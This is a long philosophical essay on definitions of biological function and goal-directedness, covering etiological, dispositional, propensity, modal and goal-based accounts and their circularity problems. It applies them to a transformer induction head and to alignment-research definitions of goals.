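The word "function" appears on both sides of the definition. That might be acceptable if we already understood the second use, but it refers to the function of the larger system, to which the same definition applies. To know that the vacuole is for expelling water, we would first have to know what the whole organism is for. The organism may have no function, and if it has one, it must be a contribution to the function of a still larger system.

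Suppose a series of nested systems starts with the heart, *s*₀, followed by the circulatory system, *s*₁, and the animal, *s*₂. The proposal implies that each *s*ₖ has a function only if *s*ₖ₊₁ has one. If the series ends with some outermost *s*ₙ, then *s*ₙ has no function because nothing contains it. Then *s*ₙ₋₁ has none either, and so on inwards to the heart. If the series never ends, the proposal allows either that every system in it has a function or that none does, and gives no way to decide which.

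To stop the regress, a theorist must find something a system does that matters to the functions of its parts but is not itself a function. Carl Hempel had suggested the "proper working order" of the organism. Cummins replies that to be in proper working order is just to be able to perform one's functions properly, so the suggestion relies on the idea of function without using the word.

Health and survival are better candidates, because they don't obviously mean "performing functions". But in some salmon species the working of the sex organs kills the fish, and the organs still have a function. Conversely, adrenalin speeds up the metabolism and so helps overweight people lose harmful fat, which is good for their health but is not what adrenalin is for. Appealing to the survival of the species instead of the individual handles the salmon case, but Cummins asks us to imagine that flying no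 longer helps pigeons to maintain their species, perhaps because food is plentiful and predators are few. He thinks we would still say that their wings are for flying, and an anatomist would still want to explain how they fly.

He concludes that any theory that names a special condition in advance has one of two faults. If it treats maintaining that condition as a function of the system, it either starts the regress or ends in a function it doesn't define. If it doesn't treat maintaining the condition as a function, it doesn't explain why we should call contributions to the condition "functions". The second fault matters less here, because a definition that simply names survival doesn't presuppose functions, even though it may fail to explain why biologists care about them. Other philosophers end the regress in a goal of the system, which raises the separate question of whether they can define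 goals without functions.

Cummins's own definition avoids the regress because it requires only that the larger system have a *capacity* and that an analysis explain it. Pigeons can fly whether or not they are for anything, so a zoologist can ascribe functions to their wings and muscles when explaining how they fly.

### What relativity costs

On Cummins's view, every function is relative to an analysis. "The heart is for pumping" is therefore incomplete, like "Leeds is to the north". Cummins says the heart claim sounds complete because nearly everyone who talks about hearts has the same analysis in mind.

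Bigelow and Pargetter take this to mean that there are no functions in nature. On such a theory, they say, kidneys have one function for the anatomist and another for the chef. They object that kidneys would have had the same functions even if nobody had ever been interested in kidneys.

Their objection is partly right. Once someone has specified the system, the capacity and the analysis, nobody's interests affect whether the part makes the contribution. Hearts moved oxygen around by pumping long before there were physiologists. But the choice of one analysis over another does depend on people. The appendix contributes to appendicitis as objectively as the heart contributes to circulation, so without that choice Cummins has no sharp distinction between what a part is for and what it merely happens to do.

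Cummins's definition avoids appeal to goals only when it states a function relative to a named analysis. The relativised claim doesn't mention anyone's aims. But anyone who uses the definition to say what the heart is for, without naming an analysis, relies on what people generally want to explain when they study hearts. That is a human goal, though a different one from that of a manufacturer who wants clear windscreens.

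The second drawback is that the account rules out malfunction, since by clause (a) a heart that cannot pump is not for pumping. Cummins allows that we might say a device's function is to prevent accidents even if it cannot prevent them. But he treats this as a remark about the designer's intentions, and sets such remarks aside because the sciences he has in mind do not use them.

Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, report that even dispositional theorists disagree about whether an adequate theory must provide a basis for the norms that functions involve. Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, argues that physiologists use two notions of function to explain how bodies and brains work, a minimal one and one that concerns a part's normal and proper function. She thinks neither matches Cummins's original definition,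 which would mean that his definition doesn't fit even the sciences it seems to suit best.

One could make room for some malfunctions by treating capacities as relative to conditions. A weak heart that pumps well enough with medication has the capacity to pump well, so it can have that function even though it fails to pump well in ordinary conditions. This is a sensible way to describe many patients, but Cummins's definition doesn't determine which conditions are ordinary. The approach also doesn't help with a heart so malformed that no available treatment would make it pump.

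### Survival in the natural habitat

Bigelow and Pargetter want functions that do not depend on anyone's interests. On their propensity account, a part has a function just when it gives the creature a propensity that enhances its survival. A propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances. A fragile glass has a propensity to break when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. Similarly, most bees never use their stings, but a sting still has its function because it would help if used.

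Bigelow and Pargetter model their account of function on fitness. Critics of Darwin used to complain that "the survival of the fittest" is empty, since the fittest are by definition those that survive. The complaint fails if fitness is a tendency to survive, because a tendency can explain an outcome and can also exist without it. Bigelow and Pargetter think the etiological account makes the critics' mistake about function. If having a function means having contributed to survival, a part's function cannot explain why the part survived. On their own account it can, since the part had its function from the start. An etiologist can reply that hearts survived because they pumped, which is the same explanation without the word "function".

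The two accounts disagree mainly about parts that are new or no longer useful. A useful new part has a function at once on the propensity account, but not on the etiological one. A part that stops being useful loses its function on the propensity account, at least once the new conditions count as the creature's habitat. Bigelow and Pargetter also imagine a world exactly like ours that formed by chance five minutes ago. They think its hearts would be for pumping, as their account implies.

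The heart's sound is a problem again, since doctors now use it in diagnosis. The account seems to imply that the sound is for alerting doctors, which Bigelow and Pargetter admit seems wrong. They suggest excluding automatic by-products, as the sound would be there whether or not it helped anyone. But they leave the exact formulation open, and excluding every unavoidable effect may exclude too much. If pumping blood unavoidably makes a noise, it also unavoidably raises the pressure in the arteries, and that effect is not so obviously a mere by-product.

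A more basic question is where the part must help its owner survive, since gills would not help a fish on land. Bigelow and Pargetter answer that the effect must enhance survival in the creature's natural habitat. They admit that "natural habitat" is vague for domestic animals and after a sudden change of environment, but many useful scientific terms are vague in this way.

The difficulty starts when they extend the term "natural habitat" to organs. A heart's surroundings are the rest of the body, and its pumping may do nothing for survival if the lungs have failed. We still say that the heart is for pumping, so its natural habitat has to be a body in which the other organs work. They describe this habitat as "a functioning, healthy, interconnected system of organs or parts" of the type usual for the species. If "healthy" means that the organs do what they are for, the definition is circular,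 because we need to know what the lungs are for to say what the heart is for, and we need to know what the heart is for to say what the lungs are for.

One way out could be to read "usual" statistically, and describe a heart's habitat by what lungs, kidneys and the other organs do in most members of the species. A biologist could find this out by examining animals and counting, without first deciding what any organ is for, provided there was a way to tell lungs from kidneys that didn't rely on function, such as descent. But then a disease that affected most members of the species would become part of the natural habitat. If nearly everyone's lungs were failing, the heart's function would depend on what pumping does for people with failing lungs.

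The best answer comes from a related account by Denis Walsh, which Nanay describes in *A Modal Theory of Function*. Walsh makes functions relative to a "selective regime", meaning all the factors around a trait that could affect the fitness of organisms that have it. These include physiological factors, and therefore the other organs. We can specify a regime by listing its contents, such as how much oxygen the air contains, how much of it the lungs pass into the blood, and how fast the kidneys filter. We can list what the lungs do without mentioning what they should do. Relative to those conditions, pumping is a function of the heart if it would raise the organism's chances of survival.

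Listing the conditions answers the charge of circularity, since "healthy" was only shorthand for conditions a physiologist could write down. But it doesn't explain why one list is the natural one. We could choose the conditions that are most common now, but an epidemic would change them. We could choose the conditions under which the species evolved, but that would bring history back in. We could also let the investigator choose, but then functions would be relative, much as they are for Cummins. A propensity account that avoids the circle this way has to accept one of these consequences.

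Specifying a habitat also doesn't give a defective part a function. A malformed heart that cannot pump gives its owner no tendency to survive by pumping, however healthy the other organs are. Nanay reports Peter Godfrey-Smith's argument that Bigelow and Pargetter waver between the propensities of tokens and those of types, and that only the type reading is plausible. If hearts in general would help their owners by pumping, the malformed heart can have that function as a member of the type, but the account then needs a criterion for what makes it a heart.

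### What a part would do if it did F

On Nanay's modal theory, a part has the function of doing F if its doing F *would* contribute to its owner's fitness, even if the part doesn't do F or isn't able to. The theory is meant to allow for malfunction without using types, which is how Nanay hopes to avoid the circularity argument he brings against the other accounts. Huber (2013), in *The Modal Theory of Function*, gives these as the two main advantages Nanay claims for it.

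To make this exact, Nanay uses the language of possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way that things could have been, and it is closer to the actual world the less it differs from it. The definition is then:

An organism's part *x* has, at time *t*, the function of doing F if and only if there is a relatively close possible world in which *x* does F at *t* and thereby contributes to the organism's inclusive fitness, and that world is closer to the actual world than any in which *x* does F at *t* without contributing to it.

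Suppose your heart cannot pump. In the closest possible worlds where it does pump, its pumping presumably helps keep you alive. Your heart therefore has the function of pumping but fails to perform it.

The comparison between worlds is meant to limit the number of functions. Nanay's left foot could serve as a paddle for swimming fast, and in some possible worlds that improves his fitness by making him famous or attractive. But in the closest worlds where he paddles with it, it brings no such benefit, so paddling isn't its function. He accepts that paddling may be a function of the Olympic swimmer Michael Phelps's feet. The restriction to relatively close worlds excludes wilder cases. Scratching your ear would be very useful if it killed approaching predators, but the worlds where it does are too remote to count.

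Neander and Rosenberg offered two counterexamples, which Nanay reports in his reply. One is a man who cannot digest lactose, the sugar in milk. Digesting it would benefit him, so the theory seems to imply that he has a mechanism for digesting lactose and that it is malfunctioning. But this inability is normal for an adult of his ancestry. The other is a part that will later gain a useful ability. The ability would also be useful now, so the theory seems to imply that the part already has the corresponding function.

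Nanay answers that which worlds count as relatively close depends on what we are trying to explain. If we want to know what a part could do as it is, we keep its internal properties the same and vary its surroundings. In no relatively close world does the part then do something that would require a different structure, so that activity is not its function. If we want to know what the present surroundings would reward, we keep the surroundings the same and vary the part, and the activity does count as its function. Nanay thinks the theory should give different answers to these two questions.

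This reply makes it hard to account for malfunction. If we hold a malformed heart's internal properties fixed, it doesn't pump in any relatively close world, so it isn't for pumping and doesn't malfunction. We can count it as malfunctioning only if we let those properties vary, yet we have to hold the properties of the man's gut fixed to avoid saying that it is for digesting lactose. Nanay can make each choice for a different inquiry. But anyone who wants both ordinary verdicts has to treat the heart and the gut differently, and the natural reason to do so is that hearts are supposed to pump and this man's gut isn't supposed to digest lactose.

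Artiga (2014), in *The Modal Theory of Function Is Not about Functions*, turns this into a general objection. He asks whose explanatory interests determine which worlds count. If anyone's interests count, a heart might have no function for some people, and scientists who disagreed about functions might merely have different interests. If only scientists' interests count, the theory may assume what it should explain, since scientists are interested in certain effects partly because they already take them to be functions.

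Artiga also argues that the theory gives the wrong functions even without adjusting the set of worlds. Nightingales please people by singing, and people may feed them for it, so the theory implies that their song is for pleasing people. It also implies that noses are for supporting glasses. But the theory can also give too few functions. Suppose someone's retina and optic nerve are both damaged. In the closest world where the retina responds to light, the nerve is still damaged, so the response doesn't increase the person's fitness. The theory therefore gives the retina no function, although it would give it one if the nerve were sound. Bigelow and Pargetter introduced the concept of an organ's natural habitat to deal with cases like this. Nanay could likewise consider only worlds in which the nerve is sound, but he would need a reason for choosing them that doesn't depend on what nerves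 are for.

The theory also makes some biological questions too easy. Many butterflies have markings on their wings that look like eyes. Biologists have suggested that these frighten predators, draw attacks away from vulnerable parts of the body, or attract mates. Each effect would be useful if the markings had it, so Artiga thinks the theory would count all three as functions almost automatically. But biologists want to know what the markings actually do. He also compares a kiwi, whose wings are remnants of wings that flew, with a sparrow whose wing has been deformed by a mutation. If the worlds in which the kiwi can fly are as close as those in which the sparrow can, the theory has to treat the two wings alike, whereas a biologist would say that the kiwi's wing has lost its function and the sparrow's is failing to perform one.

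That contrast is easier to draw with history, provided that an etiological account can explain how functions are lost. In *Two arguments for the etiological theory over the modal theory of biological function*, Leahy and Huber (2017) offer a theory of function loss and use it to answer an objection to the etiological theory that had seemed to favour Nanay's modal theory. They also argue that the modal theory has two internal problems.

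Nanay's definition is not openly circular, since it refers to fitness and closeness between worlds but not to functions. If a fixed rule determines which worlds to consider, it probably isn't circular at all. But no single rule that Nanay describes gives the ordinary verdicts on all three of the malformed heart, the lactose-intolerant gut and the damaged retina. An investigator who chooses the worlds case by case can get all three verdicts, but seems to need some prior idea of what the parts are for. If the choice depends only on the investigator's aims, the theory relies on a human goal and, as Artiga notes, could not then help explain what it is to have a goal.

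### The definition applied to an induction head

Survival and inclusive fitness do not apply straightforwardly to a trained network. Low training loss could replace them, but the modal theory would then ascribe functions very freely. Many attention heads have nothing to do with copying, yet would reduce the loss if they had an induction head's weights and copied. All these heads are for copying if worlds with such different weights are close enough to count. Excluding those worlds avoids this result, but then a ruined induction head is not for copying either.

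Cummins's definition needs no substitute for survival. For the induction head, one can fill in its variables as follows.

| Variable | Heart | Induction head |
|---|---|---|
| *x*, the part | the heart | the induction head |
| *s*, the system | the circulatory system | the transformer, including its previous-token head |
| ψ-ing, what the system can do | transporting food, oxygen and waste | making B more likely after a second A, when B followed the first |
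| φ-ing, what the part can do | pumping blood | attending to B's position and adding B's identity to the output |
| A, the analysis | the usual physiology of circulation | the previous-token head records at B that A came before it; the induction head finds this record and copies B |

Relative to an analysis A, this head is for copying if and only if it can copy in this transformer and A adequately accounts for the transformer's ability to continue repeated patterns, partly by appealing to the head's copying. This definition refers to weights, activity and predictions, but not to functions or goals. It doesn't require the transformer itself to be for anything, so it doesn't start a regress. It also allows for redundancy. In some models, removing the strongest induction head changes little, but if that is because other components can do the same copying, the head may still be for copying, just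 as Cummins's left kidney has a function even though the right one could do its work.

The analysis does well on Cummins's three measures. Each head only compares and moves vectors, which is simpler than, and quite different from, continuing a phrase that is new to the network. The organisation matters too, because the induction head searches for a record that the earlier head must write first. By contrast, an analysis of how the processor gets warm would add up many small amounts of heat, much as an analysis of circulatory noise would add up smaller noises. The definition therefore gives some reason to call the head's copying a function and its heat a side effect, though only as a matter of degree.

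Suppose that C follows the second A, but the network confidently predicts B. A researcher explaining the network's capacity to make this kind of mistake would describe the same two-step mechanism, with the same simple parts in the same organisation. This explanation does as well on all three measures as the explanation of correct predictions. Relative to that analysis, the induction head has the function of producing errors. Most researchers would rather say that the head is for predicting repeated text and that the errors are a side effect. They may have good grounds for this in how often text repeats, how training shaped the head, or what people want from the network, but Cummins's definition does not refer to any of these.

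The definition also doesn't allow the head to malfunction in the full sense. If someone sets all the head's K weights to zero, every earlier position gets the same score, and the head can only pass on an average of them all. It can no longer pick out B and copy it, so by clause (a) copying is no longer its function. We can still say that the head used to copy, that similar heads in other networks copy, or that its engineers wish it did. But to say that *this* head is failing to do what it is for, we would have to use one of those comparisons as the standard.

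## Function as contribution to a goal, and whether goals can be defined without functions

On Cummins's definition, an induction head is for producing errors as much as it is for predicting repeated text. If a language model had the goal of predicting text, we could distinguish the two, because the head's copying would contribute to that goal when the text repeats and work against it when it doesn't. A goal could also end the regress Cummins identified, in which a part's function depends on the function of the system containing it, and so on. The heart's function would depend on what the animal tends towards, and the animal itself would not have to be *for* anything.

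### Why bring goals in

Tugby argues for goals by trying to show that each rival account counts too many or too few things as functions. Accounts based on history count too few. In 1982, Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba introduced the term "exaptation" for features whose current use is not what selection originally favoured them for. The large feathers on birds' forelimbs may first have helped to catch insects, and bones may first have stored minerals such as phosphate, but feathers are now for flying and bones for support. Historical accounts can handle these examples by counting only recent contributions, but they still exclude new parts, which have no history of selection. *Rethinking Biological Functions* gives the examples of a bacterium's useful new trait and a newly invented gadget, which also seems to have a function.

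Dispositional accounts like Cummins's count too many effects as functions. Some genes cause cancer, but nobody thinks their function is to damage the body. According to Tugby, this is because the damage works against the organism's goal, assuming that goal is to survive and reproduce. *Teleological Functions* (2021) also presents contribution to a goal as an underappreciated third option alongside causal roles and selected effects.

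Christopher Boorse gave the account a precise form in 1976. His definition refers to a system *S*, a goal *G*, an item *X* and a time *t*. At *t*, *X* performs the function of *Z*-ing, relative to *S* and *G*, if and only if

(a) *X* is *Z*-ing at *t*, and

(b) *X*'s *Z*-ing contributes causally to *G*, which is a goal of the goal-directed system *S*.

Suppose that a pocketbook stops a bullet from hitting a soldier. For Boorse, the book performs the function of stopping a bullet on that occasion, because it contributes to the soldier's goal of staying alive. It would *have* that function only if it made the same contribution often.

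The definition makes functions relative to a system but not to anyone's interests. Eating insects helps a bird survive, and arguably also helps maintain its species and keep the insect population stable. These are different claims about function, and each is true or false regardless of what biologists want to explain, provided that the systems really have those goals.

In 1979, Fred Adams used the same restriction to argue that only goal-directed systems have parts with functions. The moon causes the tides, and a physicist can analyse in detail how, but nobody would say that the moon is for moving the sea. Adams explains this by saying that the moon's effect on the sea does not serve any system's goal. This explanation is persuasive only if we can tell that animals have goals, and that the earth and moon do not, without first deciding which things have functions.

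### Noses and spectacles

Boorse uses statistics to say what hearts in general are for. He defines the normal function of a type of organ as the contribution it typically makes to survival and reproduction among members of the species of the same sex and a similar age.

Neander objected that noses support spectacles, which is good for the people who wear them. If most people wore spectacles, Boorse would have to say that supporting them was a normal function of the nose. He accepts this, because he thinks noses can acquire a new function, just as sea turtles' flippers have acquired the function of digging. The comparison is fair, since both effects are common and useful. But the nose was a standard example of a benefit that is *not* a function, and Boorse gives up the example without explaining it. Requiring a contribution to a goal excludes effects that harm the system or make no difference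 to it, but it does not exclude lucky benefits.

The statistics also account for malfunction. Neither a badly diseased heart nor a wooden spoon can pump blood, but only the heart is defective, because it belongs to a type whose members typically pump. Critics ask what Boorse would say if a pandemic left very few hearts beating. He replies that we should look at a longer period, since two days of worldwide darkness would not stop eyes from being for seeing. Tugby reports that the period seems to be anywhere from two lifetimes to a thousand years. Boorse therefore needs some history, though only as a record of what hearts have usually done. He also needs a way to identify hearts. If he identified them by function, Nanay's circularity argument would apply, but he could identify them by descent, as an etiologist can.

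### A thermostat and a ball in a bowl

Boorse defines functions in terms of a goal-directed system. If "goal-directed" meant "for bringing something about", the definition would still be circular, because it would explain what a part is for by what the whole system is for. From the 1940s, researchers in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and animals, tried to define goal-directedness purely by behaviour and mechanism. On their view, a system is directed towards a state if it can reach that state from different starting points or by different routes (plasticity) and compensates for disturbances that would otherwise keep it from that state (persistence).

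Ernest Nagel made this more exact. He described a system *S* by the states of its parts, with *G* as a state that the whole system can be in. Suppose *S* is in *G*, and a change in one part or in the environment would take it out of *G* if the rest of the system stayed as it was. *S* is directed towards *G* if, for some range of such changes, its parts adjust so that *S* stays in *G* or returns to it. The wider the range, the more strongly directed the system is.

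A heated room is a simple case. Let *E* be the outdoor temperature in degrees Celsius and *H* the fraction of the time that the heater is on, and suppose that the room settles at the temperature

*T* = *E* + 40*H*

When it is 10 degrees outside, the heater has to run a quarter of the time to keep the room at 20. If the outdoor temperature fell to 0 and the heater still ran a quarter of the time, the room would cool to 10. But as the room starts to cool, the thermostat's bimetallic strip bends and keeps the heater's switch closed for longer. Once the heater is running half the time, the room is back at 20. The system can also compensate for a change in its own parts. If the heater loses half its power when it is 10 degrees outside, so that *T* = *E* + 20*H*, running it twice as long makes up for the loss. With the heater at full power, the system can hold the room at 20 as long as the outdoor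 temperature is between −20, when the heater runs all the time, and 20, when it never runs.

This description does not mention functions or what anyone wants. It lets us say that the strip is for gauging temperature, because its bending helps keep the room at 20, and that the click of the switch is a side effect. An engineer could also discover the system's goal before knowing what any part is for, by opening a window and then measuring the temperature. So for the thermostat, defining functions in terms of goals seems to avoid circularity.

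Unfortunately, the analysis also fits a ball in a bowl. Wherever the ball is in the bowl and whichever way you push it, it rolls back to the bottom. It therefore seems to have the goal of resting at the bottom, and the sides of the bowl seem to have the function of returning it there.

Nagel excluded such cases by requiring the relevant variables to be independent of one another. The governor on some steam engines meets this requirement. Its spinning arms spread as the engine speeds up, which reduces the steam supply, but if someone disconnects it, any engine speed is compatible with any arm position. The ball's variables are not independent, because under the laws of physics the distance it has moved determines the force that returns it. Other theorists require negative feedback, in which some of a system's output returns as an input that limits further output. The thermostat meets both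 conditions and the ball meets neither.

Tugby suggests that the ball could instead count as goal-directed to a low degree, and he leans towards accepting such cases. This would weaken his argument for goals, which was that they limit what has a function. A theory that gives functions to the sides of a bowl is not much stricter than one on which mists are for making rainbows. Nagel's condition limits functions more, without mentioning goals or purposes.

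His condition also matters for neural networks, because people often compare gradient descent to a ball rolling downhill. If someone disturbs a weight during training, later steps will usually bring the loss back down, but only because a program computes the slope of the loss and changes the weights accordingly. Without the program, any slope is compatible with any change in the weights, as with the disconnected governor. On Nagel's analysis, a network together with its training program therefore plausibly counts as directed towards low loss, whatever the engineers want. The induction head contributes to low loss when it makes correct predictions more likely, and its errors do not contribute. Cummins's definition could not draw this distinction. Once training ends, however, the weights no longer change in response to errors, so the head then has a function of this kind only if the network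 belongs to some other goal-directed system.

### Goals that a system never reaches

A homing missile that is led away by a decoy still had the goal of hitting its target. A definition of goals that requires success gives the wrong result here, while one that doesn't must specify what else made hitting the target the goal. Israel Scheffler gave the example of a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which no mouse comes. The cat's behaviour is consistent with the goal of catching a mouse, but also with the goal of catching a bird.

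An obvious solution is to consider what the system *would* do in other circumstances. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, thinks this probably gives reductionists, who want to define goals without using notions like purpose, their best chance of success. A definition for the cat might be:

The cat's crouching is directed towards catching a mouse if and only if the cat would catch a mouse if one appeared, adjusting to the mouse's movements as necessary.

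Tugby argues that this fails in the same ways as similar definitions of dispositions. On one such definition, a wire is live if and only if current would flow from it into a conductor that touched it. C. B. Martin imagined a device, the electro-fink, that cuts the power at the moment of contact. The wire is live until then, although current would not flow if a conductor touched it. Similarly, the cat's owner could offer it salmon just as the mouse appears. The cat would then lose interest in the mouse, so the definition wrongly implies that it was not waiting for one.

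David Lewis tried to repair the definition of dispositions by requiring the object to keep the internal property that underlies the disposition for long enough. One could likewise require the cat's relevant psychological states to stay the same. That resolves the salmon counterexample, but others remain. Boron rods can prevent a chain reaction in a pile of uranium by absorbing radiation, without removing the uranium's disposition to react. Similarly, confusing shadows might make a bird of prey miss every time, although its goal is to kill.

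The definition can also be too broad. A styrofoam dish is not fragile, but it would break when struck if the noise made someone nearby angry enough to tear it apart. Likewise, Scheffler's cat would go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, but it is not crouching in order to get cream.

One could try to rule out interference, but interference is hard to define. There may be indefinitely many possible obstacles, too many to list. If an obstacle is whatever stops the cat from catching the mouse, the definition becomes trivial, because it means only that the cat would catch the mouse unless something stopped it. If the definition requires that the cat's goal not change, it is circular, because it uses the notion it is supposed to define. Tugby thinks a definition is unlikely to avoid counterexamples, circularity and triviality all at once, because philosophers have tried for decades to find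 such a definition of dispositions and it is far from clear that anyone has succeeded. He doesn't claim to have proved it impossible.

These examples mostly involve animals with desires, but the problem also arises for simple machines. Suppose someone puts a candle near the thermostat, which keeps the strip five degrees warmer than the air in the room. The thermostat now holds the strip at 20 degrees and the room at 15. The candle is interfering if the thermostat's goal is to keep the room at 20, but if the goal is to keep the strip at 20, the thermostat is working as well as ever. Everything it did before the candle was there was consistent with both goals. One could say that the candle interferes because the strip is for gauging the temperature of the *room*, but this uses a part's function to decide what the system's goal is. Since the part's function was supposed to depend on that goal,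 the definition would be circular.

### The same problem in AI alignment

Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, face the same difficulty. The Alignment Forum's reference page *Goal-Directedness* describes goal-directedness as the property of aiming at a goal, and a goal as a state of the world that an agent tries to achieve. This is circular unless we can say what an agent is trying to achieve without knowing its goals. Other writers in the field define goals as what goal-directed systems push towards, and acknowledge that this is also circular without an independent account of such systems.

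Another proposal identifies goals with utility functions, which assign a number to each possible course of events according to how desirable it is. Rohin Shah has pointed out that this makes goals trivial without further restrictions. Whatever a system does, its behaviour maximises the function that assigns 1 to exactly that course of events and 0 to all others, so even a stone would count as having a goal.

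LessWrong's *Goal-Directedness* describes an "implicit" form of goal-directedness, in which an agent may have no internal representation of a goal but still acts in ways that make its environment converge on a certain state. This is close to the cybernetic analysis. It avoids circularity, but it needs something like Nagel's condition to exclude a ball settling at the bottom of a bowl.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a measure of goal-directedness relative to a known utility function, a class of possible utility functions, or a set of variables. We could use it to measure how strongly a thermostat's behaviour is directed towards a certain room temperature or a certain strip temperature, but we would first have to choose these as candidates. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness indicates only how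 well a formal model fits a system, and is not an objective measure.

If so, a part's function would depend on the choice of model, much as Cummins holds that it depends on the choice of analysis. How well a model fits would still be objective, so some goals could fit a system much better than others. But goals would not provide the independent limit on functions that Boorse and Adams wanted.

### Irreducible powers and the reductionist's reply

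Tugby's own solution is to stop trying to define goals in other terms. He thinks things have powers, which are real properties that dispose them to behave in certain ways, and that every power is by its nature directed towards an outcome. Salt has the power to dissolve even if it never touches water. A system is goal-directed when it is complex and has powers that are plastic and persistent. On this view, the cat's power is directed towards catching a mouse even if no mouse appears. Facts about what the cat would do are true because of the power and do not define it.

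According to Tugby, a power can be directed towards something that never happens because it is directed towards a *type* of event, which exists as an abstract object even if no event of that type occurs. He thinks this account can cover physically impossible goals, such as accelerating a spaceship beyond the speed of light. He leaves open whether logically impossible goals, such as proving a false mathematical conjecture, need a different account.

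If Tugby is right, we can define functions in terms of goals without circularity, because goals do not depend on functions. But we still cannot say what a part is for without appealing to goals, since his theory treats directedness towards an end as basic. Some critics complain that this directedness is no easier to understand than dispositions. The theory also doesn't settle the case of the candle. The thermostat has a power to keep the room at 20 in ordinary conditions and a power to keep its strip at 20, and both are plastic and persistent. Tugby says that a system's goal is whatever its *characteristic* powers are directed towards, but this doesn't determine which of the two is characteristic.

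Tugby also asks reductionists what makes it true that a system would behave in a certain way, and suspects that they will have to mention its goals. For a thermostat, they can answer without mentioning goals. The strip would bend in the cold because its two metals contract by different amounts, and the heater would come on because the bent strip would close the switch. Reductionists still have to say which of these facts determine the thermostat's goal.

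They can also borrow an idea from the debate about dispositions. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman propose that a thing is disposed to do something in certain conditions if it would do it in a suitable proportion of cases where those conditions hold. By the same test, the cat might count as waiting for a mouse if it would catch one in enough of the cases where a mouse appeared. Salmon and other distractions would then matter less, as long as they are rare. Tugby considers Manley and Wasserman's proposal one of the more promising recent ones, though he notes that critics have raised a triviality worry about it too. Applied to the cat, the proposal also doesn't exclude the cream, which the cat would reliably go after.

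Adams proposed handling the cream example by requiring a goal-directed system to contain a representation of its goal. In a thermostat, this might be the position of the temperature dial, though Tugby doubts that a thermostat literally represents anything. The requirement also risks circularity, because some philosophers, including Millikan and Neander, explain representation by appeal to functions. Anyone who accepts such a theory cannot use representation to define the goals on which functions depend.

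*Teleology as Higher-Order Causation* (Koons, 1998) defines a system's teleological properties (those involving ends or purposes) in terms of its present internal organisation and general facts about causality and chance. If such a definition succeeds, it needs neither history nor Tugby's irreducible directedness.

The simplest reply may be to accept that some systems have no single goal. Nagel's analysis lets us say, without mentioning functions, that the thermostat is directed towards both a certain room temperature and a certain strip temperature. Some functions would then be indeterminate, because the mechanism does not determine whether the strip is for regulating the room's temperature or only its own. The owner, sitting in a room at 15 degrees, would say it is for regulating the room's, but that answer relies on the owner's goal, not the thermostat's.

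## Which circles are harmful, and whether all function talk contains one

Critics have called all three families of definitions circular, but they use the word for several different complaints, some much more serious than others.

### Circular definitions and circular facts

The simplest complaint about circularity is that a definition uses the word it defines. Cummins rejected one such definition, which says that a part's function is what it contributes to the functions of a larger system. A propensity account that requires the other organs to be "healthy" is also circular, though less obviously, if a healthy organ is one that does what it is for.

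A definition can contain the word it defines without being faulty. For example, we could define your ancestors as your parents together with the ancestors of your parents. Anyone who knows what a parent is can apply this definition by starting with your two parents and working back. The proposal about larger systems fails because it has no such starting point. A good test of a definition is whether someone who didn't already know the word could use it to find out what the word applies to.

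A circle can also lie in the facts. Suppose two contracts each take effect only once the other has. The wording is clear, but neither contract will ever take effect. The regress that Keeling and Paterson found is of this sort, since no organ could become a heart until there had already been one. Fixing it requires changing the conditions, not just the wording, as Griffiths did when he counted an organ as a heart because of how it developed.

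Conversely, circular wording need not mean that anything is wrong with the facts. A dictionary might define buying as what happens when someone sells you something, and selling as what happens when someone buys from you. A reader who knew neither word would learn little from these entries, but the circularity would not stop people from buying and selling.

### Explanations that are true by definition

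A definition can avoid both faults and still make an explanation empty. Bigelow and Pargetter argue that etiological accounts do this, because on these accounts "the trait persisted because of its function" means only that the trait persisted because of something that helped it persist.

Mitchell, in *Function, Fitness and Disposition*, rejects the analogy between function and fitness. Suppose that large size in male primates has the function of winning fights over mates. The dispositional account uses this function to explain why a large male has more offspring than a small one, while the etiological account uses it to explain why male primates are large. Mitchell concludes that the two accounts do not compete because they aim to explain different things.

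That is only a partial answer, because Bigelow and Pargetter also want to explain why a trait has persisted. Mitchell's example suggests a better one. Darwin thought that males were larger because size won them mates. In 1972 Selander suggested that the size difference allowed males and females to eat different food. Clutton-Brock and Harvey tested the two ideas in 1977 by comparing species. If Selander was right, the difference should appear in monogamous species, where a male and a female feed together. If Darwin was right, it should appear in polygamous species, where the male that wins a fight gets a harem and the loser gets no mates. They found it in the polygamous species. On both hypotheses, large size was there because of something it had done, and the evidence favoured Darwin's, so neither was true by definition.

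The word "sunburn" works similarly. The sun causes sunburn by definition, because we wouldn't use the word for a burn from a stove. But a doctor who calls the red patch on your shoulder sunburn could be wrong, because something else may have caused it. Likewise, an etiologist can't explain why males are large by saying that their size has some function or other, but can explain it by naming the effect.

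Mitchell also describes the Maring people of Papua New Guinea, who fought their neighbours in a ritual cycle of war and truce. Researchers said that the cycle's function was to distribute protein and regulate population. Vayda, one of these researchers, later objected to his own reasoning. Victorious warriors sometimes gained land, but this could explain the wars only if some mechanism connected the gain to the fighting. He then documented a land shortage in the 1950s and people who knowingly acted on it. An etiological claim about these wars could therefore have been false even though the victors benefited. On Vayda's evidence it is true because of what people wanted, so here the etiological account does rely on human goals.

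### Causal cycles

Things can also help to cause their own continued existence without contradiction. A candle flame keeps the temperature high enough for burning, vaporises more wax and draws in fresh air, so the flame at one moment helps to cause the flame at the next. If we specify the times, the circle becomes an ordinary chain of causes.

Mossio, Saborido and Moreno build their definition of function on such cycles. According to *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, a type of trait *T* has a function in a self-maintaining system *S* if and only if

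(a) *T* contributes to maintaining the organisation of *S*,

(b) that organisation helps to produce and maintain *T*, and

(c) *S* produces distinct parts that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

The heart meets all three conditions. It keeps the body going by pumping blood, the body builds and maintains the heart, and other organs contribute in other ways. A flame fails condition (c) because its chemicals all combine to produce a single pattern. Oxygen helps to maintain the body, but the body does not make it, so on this account oxygen is useful but has no function.

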